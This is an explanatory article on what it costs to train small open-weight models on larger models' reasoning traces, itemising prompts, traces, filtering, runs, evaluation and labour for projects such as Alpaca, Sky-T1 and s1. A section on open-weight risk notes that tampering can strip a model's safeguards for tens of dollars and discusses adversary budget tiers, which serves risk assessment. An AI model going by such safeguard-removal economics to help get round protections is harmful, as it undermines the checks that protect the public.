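# What it costs to train a small model on a larger model's reasoning

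## How a small model is trained on a larger model's reasoning, and what has to be paid for

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, which is why companies usually distil models. Google, for example, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The student can also be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, so whoever does the distilling need not be a large company.

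An open-weight student model with between one billion and 32 billion parameters can get markedly better at reasoning through hard mathematics and programming problems after further training on a stronger model's worked solutions. Well-known projects have reported doing this for tens or hundreds of dollars. Such headline figures, the training costs that a project or the press publicises, may cover only one step of the work.

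### What a trace teaches

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Before it answers, a reasoning model produces a long run of tokens, called a reasoning trace, in which it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result, backs out and tries again. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

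Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model on example texts, which adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token in the examples more probable. Here, each example is a problem followed by the teacher's trace and answer. After enough examples, the student works through new problems somewhat as the teacher would.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, give the most direct evidence on why copying a reasoning model's text makes another model better at solving problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Then they deliberately damaged the examples in a smaller set of traces from another teacher model. Training only on traces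 that ended in wrong answers lowered average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks by 3.2 points. Shuffling all the reasoning steps lowered it by about ten points, which left the student model no better than before training. So the student seems to learn mainly how to structure long, orderly, self-correcting work. Qwen2.5 already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge, though, and the experiment doesn't measure what it would cost to train a student that also had to learn the facts of a domain.

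The reasoning text also matters when training models to operate websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning from the training data lowered the student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting off each block of reasoning after 500 characters instead lowered it to 31.0%, perhaps because the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

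SFT is also the cheap way to do it. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own attempts and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) presents SFT on ready-made traces as a practical way for smaller models to gain strong reasoning without that machinery. Some distillation methods sit in between, with the teacher scoring text that the student writes during training. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), one such method used 14.8 times the GPU-hours of SFT in one setting and 23.1 times in another. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour.)

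### Training on text and training on probabilities

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning, which was training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, as in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. If a teacher gives 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and the rest to other tokens, and then writes "so", the written trace records only that token and not the probabilities.

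The difference is in the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Let *x* be the token the teacher wrote, *p*(*v*) the teacher's probability for any token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the student's.

- SFT on text: −log *q*(*x*)
- Matching probabilities: −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), summed over the whole vocabulary

The teacher's probabilities carry more information per example than a label alone. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives an example from image classification. If a teacher assigns high probability to two classes, the image probably lies near the boundary between them, which a single label wouldn't show.

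Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher on their own hardware can read its full distribution of token probabilities, but customers who buy access to a model through a commercial API cannot. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that requests for token probabilities are ignored and that the response field for them is always empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for the text of the final message. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation in the technical sense is not possible from API models, and that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data. From here on, "distillation" means training on the teacher's text.

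Several providers bill for reasoning tokens that they do not show in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The customer gets a summary or nothing, and pays for every token of the original reasoning either way. OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning as output. A project that wants complete traces therefore usually uses a teacher that shows them, such as DeepSeek-R1. A project that uses a closed teacher trains on answers and summaries.

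### The steps and their cost lines

The first step is to get prompts, the problems given to the teacher model. These may be free if there is a suitable public collection, but they usually need at least some sorting. Li and colleagues had a small commercial model grade mathematics problems by difficulty so that they could keep the hard ones. In a specialised domain with no such collection, people or models have to write the problems.

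The next cost is querying the teacher, which depends on the length of its responses. Providers price input and output separately, and output costs much more. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), for example, list one model's output at five times the price of its input. Reasoning traces are output, so output accounts for most of the cost. OpenAI warns that customers may pay for a response that reaches its length limit during the reasoning and see no answer. Some of the reasoning paid for may also go unused, because training setups commonly cut traces at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*.

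Filtering removes traces that are wrong, broken or useless. For mathematics, a script can compare the final answer with a known one, and for programming it can run the code, so the check is nearly free. Where no answer key exists, the trainer has to pay another model or an expert to judge. The larger cost of filtering is usually the rejected traces, which the trainer has still paid for. The cost of each kept trace therefore depends on the yield, which is the number of traces kept divided by the number paid for. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of shortening traces before training on them, one teacher attempted 345,383 questions and got 283,335 right, a yield of 82%. Harder questions or a stricter filter would lower the yield.

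Fine-tuning is the step that people picture when they hear "training cost". Its price is GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price of a GPU.

Evaluation shows whether the training worked. The student has to answer test problems, often several times each, and long reasoning makes those answers slow and expensive to generate. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning rather than SFT, reports 12,124 GPU-hours over 132 runs. About 1,515 of those hours, or one eighth, were spent evaluating the models during training.

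The first attempt may disappoint for reasons that are hard to foresee, and the trainer then repeats some or all of this work. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), the 55 pairings of eleven teachers with five students gave widely different results on the same 5,000 problems. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students trained on identical prompts with different teachers' answers, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. A trainer who discovers a poor match after buying the traces has to buy another set.

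Every step takes human labour, which a cost measured in GPU-hours leaves out. People choose the problems, write the filter, work out why a run collapsed and read the outputs. Domain knowledge can be the scarce resource.

### The formula

Put together, the lines give the full cost, all the spending needed to reach the result from a stated starting point:

**Full cost = P + T + V + (n × C) + E + L**

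The trace line has a formula of its own:

**T = (K ÷ y) × (I × a + O × b)**

*K* is the number of traces kept, and the yield *y* is the fraction of paid-for traces that are kept, so the trainer pays for *K* ÷ *y* traces. Each request uses an average of *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, where *O* includes hidden reasoning. Each input token costs *a* and each output token costs *b*.

In an invented example, a tiny project needs 1,000 traces to train on and keeps half of those it buys, so it pays for 2,000. Each request uses 2,000 input tokens at $5 per million, which costs one cent, and 9,000 output tokens at $10 per million, which costs nine cents. At ten cents a request, the 2,000 traces cost $200.

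| Symbol | What it covers | Tiny example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Prompts: finding, writing and sorting problems | $50 |
| T | Traces: everything the teacher generates, kept or not | $200 |
| V | Filtering: checking and cleaning the traces | $20 |
| C | One training run: GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour | 10 × $3 = $30 |
| n | Number of training runs, failures included | 5 |
| E | Evaluation of all the runs | $80 |
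| L | Labour: hours × hourly pay | 40 × $50 = $2,000 |
| | **Full cost** | **$2,500** |

The total is $500, excluding labour. If the yield dropped from a half to a quarter, the cost of the traces would double to $400, while the cost of each training run would stay the same. If the trainer changed teachers halfway, they would have to calculate *T* separately for each set of traces and include both amounts in the total.

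### Marginal cost and full cost

The successful training run in this example cost $30. That is the marginal cost, or what someone would pay to repeat this final step if they already had the prompts, the filtered traces and settings known to work. The full cost includes obtaining all of these, so $30 would be a misleading estimate for someone starting without them.

Researchers have good reasons to leave the cost of generating traces out of the training costs they report. One set of traces can serve many experiments, and charging its full cost to each would distort comparisons between training methods. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* notes that when *N* runs share a generation cost, each run's share is only one *N*th of it. Its training figures exclude generation, validation, final testing and the other runs in the search for good settings, and it warns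 that ratios of training costs are therefore not ratios of end-to-end costs. Preparing the traces can take more compute than training on them. In *Compress-Distill*, generating and compressing the traces took about 424 GPU-hours, while all 55 student training runs together took 281.

Even a full cost estimate needs to state what the project started with. Every budget of this kind leaves out the cost of developing the open-weight student model, though its developer may have spent millions on it. A budget can also leave out the cost of the reasoning traces. Li and colleagues took their DeepSeek-R1 traces from a public dataset, so they paid nothing for them, and the cost fell on whoever had built the dataset.

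### Why the budget matters for open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can train them further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should therefore judge such a model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. Testing for that worst case requires assuming a budget. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with a seven-figure compute budget who could do substantial further training but could not build such a model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and a brief trial of supervised fine-tuning did little in one of their two domains.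 A method's cost limits who could try it but does not show whether the attempt would succeed.

Adding a capability also costs more than removing a safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that removing safeguards through tampering takes minutes of work and tens of dollars, even for models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Teaching a model something new also means paying for prompts, reasoning traces and repeated runs. Only the first team has to pay that full cost because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a capable team can re-release its modified model for ordinary users to download and run.

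A cost estimate is precise enough for this purpose if it puts the actor in the right financial tier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts actors into five such tiers, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. In the tiny example, the $30 run falls in the lowest tier and the $2,500 full cost in the next one up. An actor who did all the work unpaid would spend $500, which is in the lowest tier, but would need the skill to do it. Zhang places the ability to fine-tune a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication.

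## The published price tags and what each one covers

Published prices for distilling a small model range from $6 to $800, mostly because projects counted different things. Some gave the price of the final training run, others gave the price of the reasoning traces, and none included wages.

### Which costs each figure includes

The first famous figure came from Stanford in March 2023, for Alpaca, a model that followed instructions but did not write out long reasoning. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of reproducing the model at under $600, most of it for data. The team paid less than $500 for an OpenAI model to write 52,000 instructions and responses, starting from 175 examples that people had written for an earlier project. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on this data took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

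The biggest omission from the published price is labour. The five student authors did the evaluation themselves, comparing answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model in a blind test (Alpaca won 90 to 89). According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the whole project took less than two months. One person working full time for eight weeks at $50 an hour would cost $16,000, about 27 times the published figure. The price also excludes the cost of training LLaMA, the model Alpaca was built on. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the authors, told the newspaper that much of Alpaca's performance seemed to come from LLaMA.

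The $450 in *Sky-T1*, a January 2025 announcement from the NovaSky team at UC Berkeley, covers much less. It is the price of one training run on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same student that Li and colleagues used. The run took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 152 GPU-hours at just under $3 each. The announcement doesn't give the cost of preparing the training data. NovaSky generated traces with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, rewrite them in a uniform format, and threw out those with wrong answers.

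The rewriting probably saved money. On one set of coding problems, NovaSky's script could confirm only about 25% of the original answers as correct, because it had to assume that the solution was in the last block of code. After the rewriting, it could confirm more than 90%. Without that step, the team would have needed three to four times as many traces from those problems to get the same number of confirmed answers.

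The $450 also excludes the cost of at least four earlier attempts. NovaSky tried students with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems improved from 16.7% to 43.3% on the AIME 2024 competition. When the team added coding problems, the score fell to 36.7%. A new mixture with harder problems of both kinds brought it back to 43.3%.

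Bespoke Labs, a company that builds tools for making training data, reused NovaSky's pipeline about two weeks later with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. The dataset's page, Hugging Face's *stratos r1*, puts the cost of generating about 17,000 traces at $800. The company's announcement, *Bespoke-Stratos*, gives no price for training. The student, recipe and number of examples were about the same as NovaSky's, so $450 is a reasonable guess for training, which would make the total about $1,250. The resulting model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024.

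Bespoke Labs also found that NovaSky's script for checking mathematics answers was rejecting many correct ones. Having GPT-4o-mini check the answers raised the share of correct solutions kept from 25% to 73%, so the same number of usable mathematics traces costs about a third as much.

The lowest of the well-known prices are for s1-32B, which researchers from Stanford and the University of Washington presented at the end of January 2025. Sources give three prices for the same training run. Willison, in *S1*, repeated a figure of $6. Niklas Muennighoff, one of the researchers, put the hardware at about $20, according to SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025), whose headline gives the third price, under $50. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or just under seven GPU-hours, so the prices work out to roughly $0.87, $2.90 and at most $7.20 per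 GPU-hour. Muennighoff's rate is close to the one NovaSky used. All three prices exclude the costs before and after the run.

Figures published in 2026 are just as low, and they also differ in what they cover. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports about $6 for a model that extracts information from radiology reports. That includes $4.88 to label 2,000 reports and $1.17 for one fine-tuning run, but the paper lists the full set of 20 runs separately. Labels are also much shorter than reasoning traces, so the $6 figure is little help in estimating what distilling reasoning would cost.

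*Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) reports a cost of $40 per subject area. Of this, $30 paid for GPT-4o to write, check and refine the traces, and $10 for a smaller model to score the student's attempts during one training run. The paper gives no cost for time on the authors' own cluster of eight consumer GPUs.

*PACT* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, reports a cost of $99.68 for its main set of traces. That consists of $44.59 for generating the traces with the teacher and $55.09 for dividing them into segments with an OpenAI model. The paper's table of training costs excludes this sum and counts only the hours of successful jobs.

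In the table below, "no" means that the published figure has no such item in it.

| Project | Published figure | Final run | Traces | Filtering | Failed or other runs | Evaluation | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 2023 | under $600 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sky-T1, 2025 | under $450 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bespoke-Stratos, 2025 | $800 | no | yes | unclear | no | no | no |
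| s1-32B, 2025 | $6, $20 or under $50 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Radiology extraction, 2026 | about $6 | yes | labels only | no | no | no | no |
| Long-document questions, 2026 | $40 | scoring only, no GPU time | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| PACT, 2026 | $99.68 | no | yes | partly | no | no | no |

### Prices for reinforcement learning

People often quote prices for reinforcement learning beside these, but they cover different things. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, so the GPU bill includes the cost of generating text, and there are no teacher traces to buy. A figure like Sky-T1's $450 excludes the cost of generating the training text.

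Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared the costs of many such projects, taking some from published reports and estimating others from training scripts and GPU rental prices. Their table lists $42 for Open-RS3, $2,268 for STILL-3 and $4,500 for DeepScaleR, all with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and $103,000 for Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model. The three small projects began with a student that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so their figures exclude the cost of that distillation.

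The same paper introduces a cheaper method, ReasonMaxxer, which costs $4 to $25 per model and uses no teacher. The student attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and training then adjusts the choices it made where it was unsure, strengthening those that led to right answers and weakening those that led to wrong ones. The price is more complete than most because it includes generating the attempts, trying several settings and picking the best version of the model. The gains on hard problems were limited, though. For $25, a 32-billion-parameter model went from 1.7% to 11.7% on AIME 2024. s1-32B reached 50% without its technique for prolonging reasoning, but its student, a further-trained version of the same 32-billion-parameter model, already scored 26.7% before distillation.

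DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 is the cost of making a teacher model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks it down into GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an earlier version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Making data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $294,000 at $2 each.

That sum is for training that started from another finished model, DeepSeek V3. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* objects that V3's own famous price, $6 million, was only the GPU cost of one stage of training. It compares quoting that figure to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. The objection applies equally to s1's $20, though the items missing from that figure are small enough to price one by one.

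### What s1 cost to make

The s1 researchers collected 59,029 questions from public sources and had Gemini Thinking Experimental, a Google reasoning model, write a trace for each. They wanted to keep a small number of hard, varied questions with good traces. To find the hard ones, they had two Qwen models attempt the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, grade the attempts. They also treated a long trace as a sign of difficulty. Claude sorted the questions by subject to help keep the final set varied.

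The *s1* (2025) researchers trained their final model on 1,000 of 59,029 traces, or 1.7%. To test whether the selection had worked, they also trained a student on the whole pool. The paper reports that this took 394 GPU-hours, compared with seven for the final model.

Nobody has published prices for these other steps, so any total has to be an estimate. The one below rests on these assumptions:

- **GPUs.** An H100 costs $3 an hour, about what NovaSky paid.
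- **Gemini traces.** The reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens, so each trace with its answer comes to 4,000. The low estimate uses $0.30 per million output tokens, the price that *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives for a budget Gemini model. The high estimate uses Bespoke Labs' cost for R1 traces, about 4.7 cents for each one kept.
- **Qwen attempts.** Both models attempted every question, with 300 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each time. Prices come from *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which lists two open models of about the larger Qwen's size. The cheaper one costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the dearer one $0.195 and $1.56.
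- **Claude.** Input costs $3 per million tokens and output $15. These rates reproduce the $294 that *MemBuilder* (2026) reports for about 58 million input and 8 million output tokens on a later Claude Sonnet model. Grading an attempt takes 1,000 tokens of input and 10 of output in the low estimate, and 2,000 and 100 in the high one. Sorting a question takes 500 and 10.
- **Evaluation.** *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025), a study by another group, ran a subset of the s1 tests on four H100s for about four hours. That is 16 GPU-hours, more than twice the time of the s1 training run.

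The evaluation line also includes one unusually wasteful test. The researchers had s1-32B answer each of the 30 AIME problems repeatedly until its reasoning was under a length limit. At the strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 tries per problem, or nearly 20,000 answers in total. The estimate assumes that each try stopped at the limit and prices the tokens at the Qwen output rates.

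| Cost line | Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini traces | 59,029 traces | $70 | $2,780 |
| Qwen attempts | 118,058 answers | $50 | $190 |
| Grading by Claude | 118,058 grades | $370 | $890 |
| Sorting by Claude | 59,029 questions | $100 | $100 |
| Final training run | 7 GPU-hours | $20 | $20 |
| Three other runs on 1,000 traces | 21 GPU-hours | $60 | $60 |
| Comparison run on all traces | 394 GPU-hours | $1,180 | $1,180 |
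| Evaluation | 16 GPU-hours and the length test | $80 | $160 |
| **Total without labour** | | **$1,930** | **$5,380** |

The final run makes up about 1% of the low total and less than half a percent of the high one. Most of the gap between the totals comes from the teacher's price. The researchers may have paid less than even the low estimate, because Google was offering the Gemini model as an experimental release and they did part of the work on a Stanford cluster.

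The researchers could have produced s1-32B without the comparison runs, which tested a claim about selection. Without those runs and the evaluation, the cost falls to between $610 and $3,980. A trainer could also save on traces by running the Qwen models first, since they need only the questions, and then buying traces only for the questions that both models got wrong.

Labour would probably cost more than all of this. At $50 an hour, 108 hours of work, or less than three weeks for one person, costs as much as the entire high estimate. Some of the work was done by hand. When an error in Gemini's API interfered with testing the teacher, the researchers pasted all 30 AIME problems into Gemini's web page.

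In Zhang's budget tiers, the $20 run falls in the lowest tier and both totals fall in the next, which goes up to $50,000. Adding several hundred hours of paid labour wouldn't change that.

### Whether the selection was worth paying for

The traces for the other three 1,000-trace runs in the estimate were chosen in simpler ways. One set was random, one was spread evenly across subjects regardless of difficulty, and one had the longest traces. The researchers tested all the students on AIME 2024, on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and on GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions). The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the difference from the selected set, in percentage points.

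| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7% (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6% (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0% (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| Evenly spread 1,000 | 26.7% (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2% (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6% (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3% (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4% (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6% (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,029 | 53.3% (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8% (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1% (−6.6 to 8.6) |

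On AIME, careful selection beat random choice by 13.3 points, and training on 59 times as much data added only another 3.3 points. The student did worst when trained on the evenly spread set. It scored 26.7%, the same as before training, so money spent on traces and a training run for that set would have bought no improvement on this test.

These results are less certain than they look, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The model trained on the selected set solved four more than the model trained on the random set, and one fewer than the model trained on the full pool. On AIME, the interval for the random set's score minus the selected set's is entirely below zero, so the selected set's advantage is probably real, but it could be as small as one problem. The interval just touches zero on MATH500 and extends well to both sides of it on GPQA Diamond. The full pool could be anywhere from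 13 points worse to 20 points better than the selected set on AIME, so the experiment can't establish that 1,000 good traces are as good as 59,000.

Such intervals may also miss some noise because they come from resampling, which cannot show how much a student's score would change if the researchers trained it again. Scores can also vary between tests of the same model. NovaSky measured the untrained Qwen student at 16.7% on AIME 2024, while the s1 researchers measured it at 26.7%. The gap is three problems, nearly as large as the benefit of selection.

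Training on 1,000 random questions would require only 1,000 traces. At the rates above, the traces and the training run would together cost between $22 and $68. Selecting the questions added about $590 to $3,900 to that cost and, if the AIME result holds, led to four more correct answers out of 30. That is a high price per extra correct answer, but still a small sum for most organisations.

Selection looks much better for a trainer who already has all 59,029 traces. The Qwen attempts, grading and sorting cost between $520 and $1,180 in total. Each training run on 1,000 traces instead of the full pool saves 387 GPU-hours, or about $1,160. Selection therefore recovers its cost by the second run at the latest, and few projects need only one run.

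### Why the low figures can still be right

*s1* reports GPU-hours accurately and lists the 394 right beside the 7. The s1 researchers also released the model's weights, the training data and the code, so anyone who downloads the 1,000 traces can repeat the final run for about $20 without paying Google or Anthropic. That $20 is the whole price for that person, apart from their own time and any testing, and adding the cost of the Gemini traces would be a mistake.

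The best argument for the low figures is that once a team publishes its traces, others can train on them without paying to generate them again. The Bespoke-Stratos traces cost $800 to generate, and Hugging Face counted 18,205 downloads of them in a single month. Many of those downloads were probably automated or never used, but if one in a hundred led to a training run, the original cost spread over that month's runs would be about $4.40 each. Larger public collections, such as OpenThoughts, have since made far more traces available in the same way.

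Later teams can build on earlier methods and findings as well as data. Bespoke Labs reused NovaSky's pipeline and training recipe, and improved the filter because NovaSky had published enough to show where it failed. It also didn't have to repeat NovaSky's trial and error with the mixture of problems. Similarly, a team that trusts the s1 result on selection can skip the 394-hour comparison run. Some of these savings therefore apply even to a subject for which nobody has published traces.

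But the traces don't transfer to other fields. Willison found that the s1 training set was mostly mathematics and science, along with 15 cryptic crossword clues. Bespoke-Stratos has about 10,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems and 1,000 science problems and puzzles. These subjects have large public collections of questions and answers that a program or a cheap model can check. Someone who wants a student model for a specialised field outside them has to find or write the questions, buy the traces and work out how to tell good ones from bad before the training run, which is all the $20 covers.

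Within the covered subjects, anyone who wants a model that reasons as well as s1-32B can download the finished weights for free. The $20 marginal price matters only to people who want to train a different student model on the same traces or mix them with their own, a smaller group than the headlines suggest.

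## Research projects that itemise generation, filtering and training

Some research teams run an open-weight teacher on their own GPUs and record how long each step takes, so their reports include costs that the published prices leave out. *Compress-Distill* is the most detailed of these reports. Generating and shortening its traces took about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as all the student training.

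### Where the GPU-hours went

The researchers took questions with known answers from public datasets, mostly medical exam questions and algebra problems. One of their two teachers was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for each token. It took 43.5 hours on eight H100s to answer the questions. Two smaller models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then each wrote a shortened version of every correct trace. The students had between 0.8 billion and 20 billion parameters. The table again prices each GPU-hour at $3.

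| Step | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher answers the questions | 348 | $1,044 |
| Llama shortens the correct traces | 67 | $200 |
| Ministral shortens the correct traces | 9 | $28 |
| 34 training runs on the Qwen teacher's data | 185 | $555 |
| 21 training runs on the other teacher's data | 96 | $288 |
| **Total** | **705** | **$2,115** |

The ratio of 1.5 is probably too low, because the hours for generating and shortening traces appear to cover only the Qwen teacher, while the training hours include students of both teachers. If the training hours include only the 34 runs on the Qwen teacher's data, the work before training took 2.3 times as long as the training.

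Most teams outside research would want one good student, not 34. Training a nine-billion-parameter student on the full-length traces took 26.7 GPU-hours, or $80. Adding the teacher's 348 GPU-hours would bring the total to about $1,125, with 93% of that spent on generating the traces.

### The cost of one trace

The teacher model used about 0.001 GPU-hours (3.6 seconds on one GPU) per question, at a cost of 0.3 cents. Some of its answers were wrong, so each correct trace cost about 0.37 cents.

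Correct traces for hard questions cost far more than this average. On simple arithmetic problems, the teacher averaged 604 tokens per response and got 99% of the questions right. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions used to test s1, it averaged 6,923 tokens and got 68% right. If GPU time is proportional to tokens, and wrong answers are as long as right ones, a correct GPQA trace costs about 1.2 cents, or 17 times as much as a correct arithmetic trace. A project aimed at expert-level questions would probably pay closer to the GPQA price.

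The correct traces in the same data total about 703 million tokens, based on the number of traces in each dataset and their average length. The $1,044 spent on running the teacher therefore works out to $1.49 per million tokens kept. The price per million tokens generated is lower, perhaps $1.20, because the $1,044 also covered traces with wrong answers.

A smaller teacher can be much cheaper. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick one of several listed options in a single step, without generating any reasoning first. Their teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, generated 16,040 decision problems in under two GPU-hours, then reasoned through each one four times. The reasoning came to about 59 million tokens and took about eight H100-hours, which works out to 41 cents per million tokens, or 0.15 cents for each problem with its four answers.

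The price difference probably comes mostly from the size of the teachers. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, while a 397-billion-parameter model must be split across several GPUs, which spend part of their time exchanging data. The larger model's weights also leave less memory for processing many questions at once.

Chen and colleagues trained their students on how often the teacher chose each option, not on its reasoning. The teacher's bill would have been the same if they had kept the reasoning traces for training, so it is still a fair guide to the cost of generating them. In an early version of the study, training one 27-billion-parameter student took 4.6 hours on a single H100 and cost $14, so the teacher again cost about twice as much as the training run. That run also included other data, and training on that data alone took 2.8 hours.

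In the same study, Gemma-4-31B, another model of similar size, used about 706 GPU-hours per million reasoned answers. That is 0.2 cents per answer, in the same range as the other estimates.

All these prices assume that the GPUs stay busy. In *Compress-Distill*, the teacher processed questions in batches of 512, which helps keep them busy. Eight rented GPUs cost $24 an hour, even while the model is loading or someone is finding out why it crashed. A team that already owns its GPUs has a much lower marginal cost. The researchers estimate that all 705 GPU-hours used about 567 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $85 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

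A team that has trained its own teacher may not need to generate any new traces. Reinforcement learning produces large numbers of answers from the teacher, which most teams have no use for afterwards. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) proposes training a student on these answers, and saved between 61,440 and 239,592 of them from each of its teachers. The traces then add no cost, but only because the team has already paid for the reinforcement learning. Someone who downloads a finished teacher doesn't get the saved answers.

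### How many traces pass the filter

Projects calculate yield in different ways. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied how reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning after being fine-tuned on plain answers. As one possible remedy, the study used GPT-5-mini to write short reasoning traces for 2,674 chemistry examples. Unlike the teachers above, GPT-5-mini ran on OpenAI's servers, so the study gives a yield but no GPU-hours.

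The first attempt produced 1,915 valid traces. A second attempt at the other 759 examples produced 493 more, so 90.1% of the examples ended up with a valid trace. The two attempts took 3,433 requests, and only 70% of those produced a valid trace. The cost formula counts every trace paid for, so it should use the 70% figure. Using 90% would understate the cost of each valid trace by 22%.

These traces also had to pass a very easy test. The teacher received the correct answer in advance and only had to explain how to reach it. A trace counted as valid if it had some text between the right markers, so nobody had to check whether the explanation was correct.

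| Project | What the filter required | Paid for | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist and colleagues | Text in the right format | 3,433 requests | 2,408 | 70% |
| *Compress-Distill*, Qwen teacher | Correct final answer | 345,383 questions | 283,335 | 82% |
| Chen and colleagues, looser filter | At least three of four answers agree | 16,040 problems | 14,829 | 92% |
| Chen and colleagues, stricter filter | The agreed answer is also the intended one | 16,040 problems | 10,331 | 64% |

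The 82% for *Compress-Distill* may be the yield per attempt rather than per question. The training datasets it lists contain only 310,932 questions, and the teacher eventually produced correct traces for 91% of those. The software was set up to resubmit questions the teacher had got wrong, so the larger total may count some questions twice. If so, 91% is the yield per question, and the two figures differ for the same reason as the 70% and 90% for the chemistry examples.

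The yields in the table therefore don't reliably predict what a new project will get, because they depend at least as much on the filter and question difficulty as on the teacher. In Chen and colleagues' study, switching from the looser filter to the stricter one raised the cost of the teacher's answers from 0.16 to 0.23 cents per kept problem, because the GPU bill stayed the same while fewer problems passed the filter.

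### What shortening the traces saves

Training cost depends on how many tokens the student processes, so shorter traces make each run cheaper. The table gives the results in *Compress-Distill* for the nine-billion-parameter student when all its weights were updated. Accuracy is the share of all test questions it answered correctly.

| Training text | Training tokens | GPU-hours per run | Accuracy | Average length of student's responses |
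|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher, full traces | 635 million | 26.7 | 86.6% | 1,814 tokens |
| Shortened by Llama | 102 million | 4.1 | 83.4% | 223 tokens |
| Shortened by Ministral | 74 million | 3.0 | 81.7% | 232 tokens |
| Cut off at the length of Ministral's version | 74 million | 3.3 | 83.0% | 370 tokens |
| Answers only, no reasoning | 24 million | 1.4 | 55.0% | 8,188 tokens |
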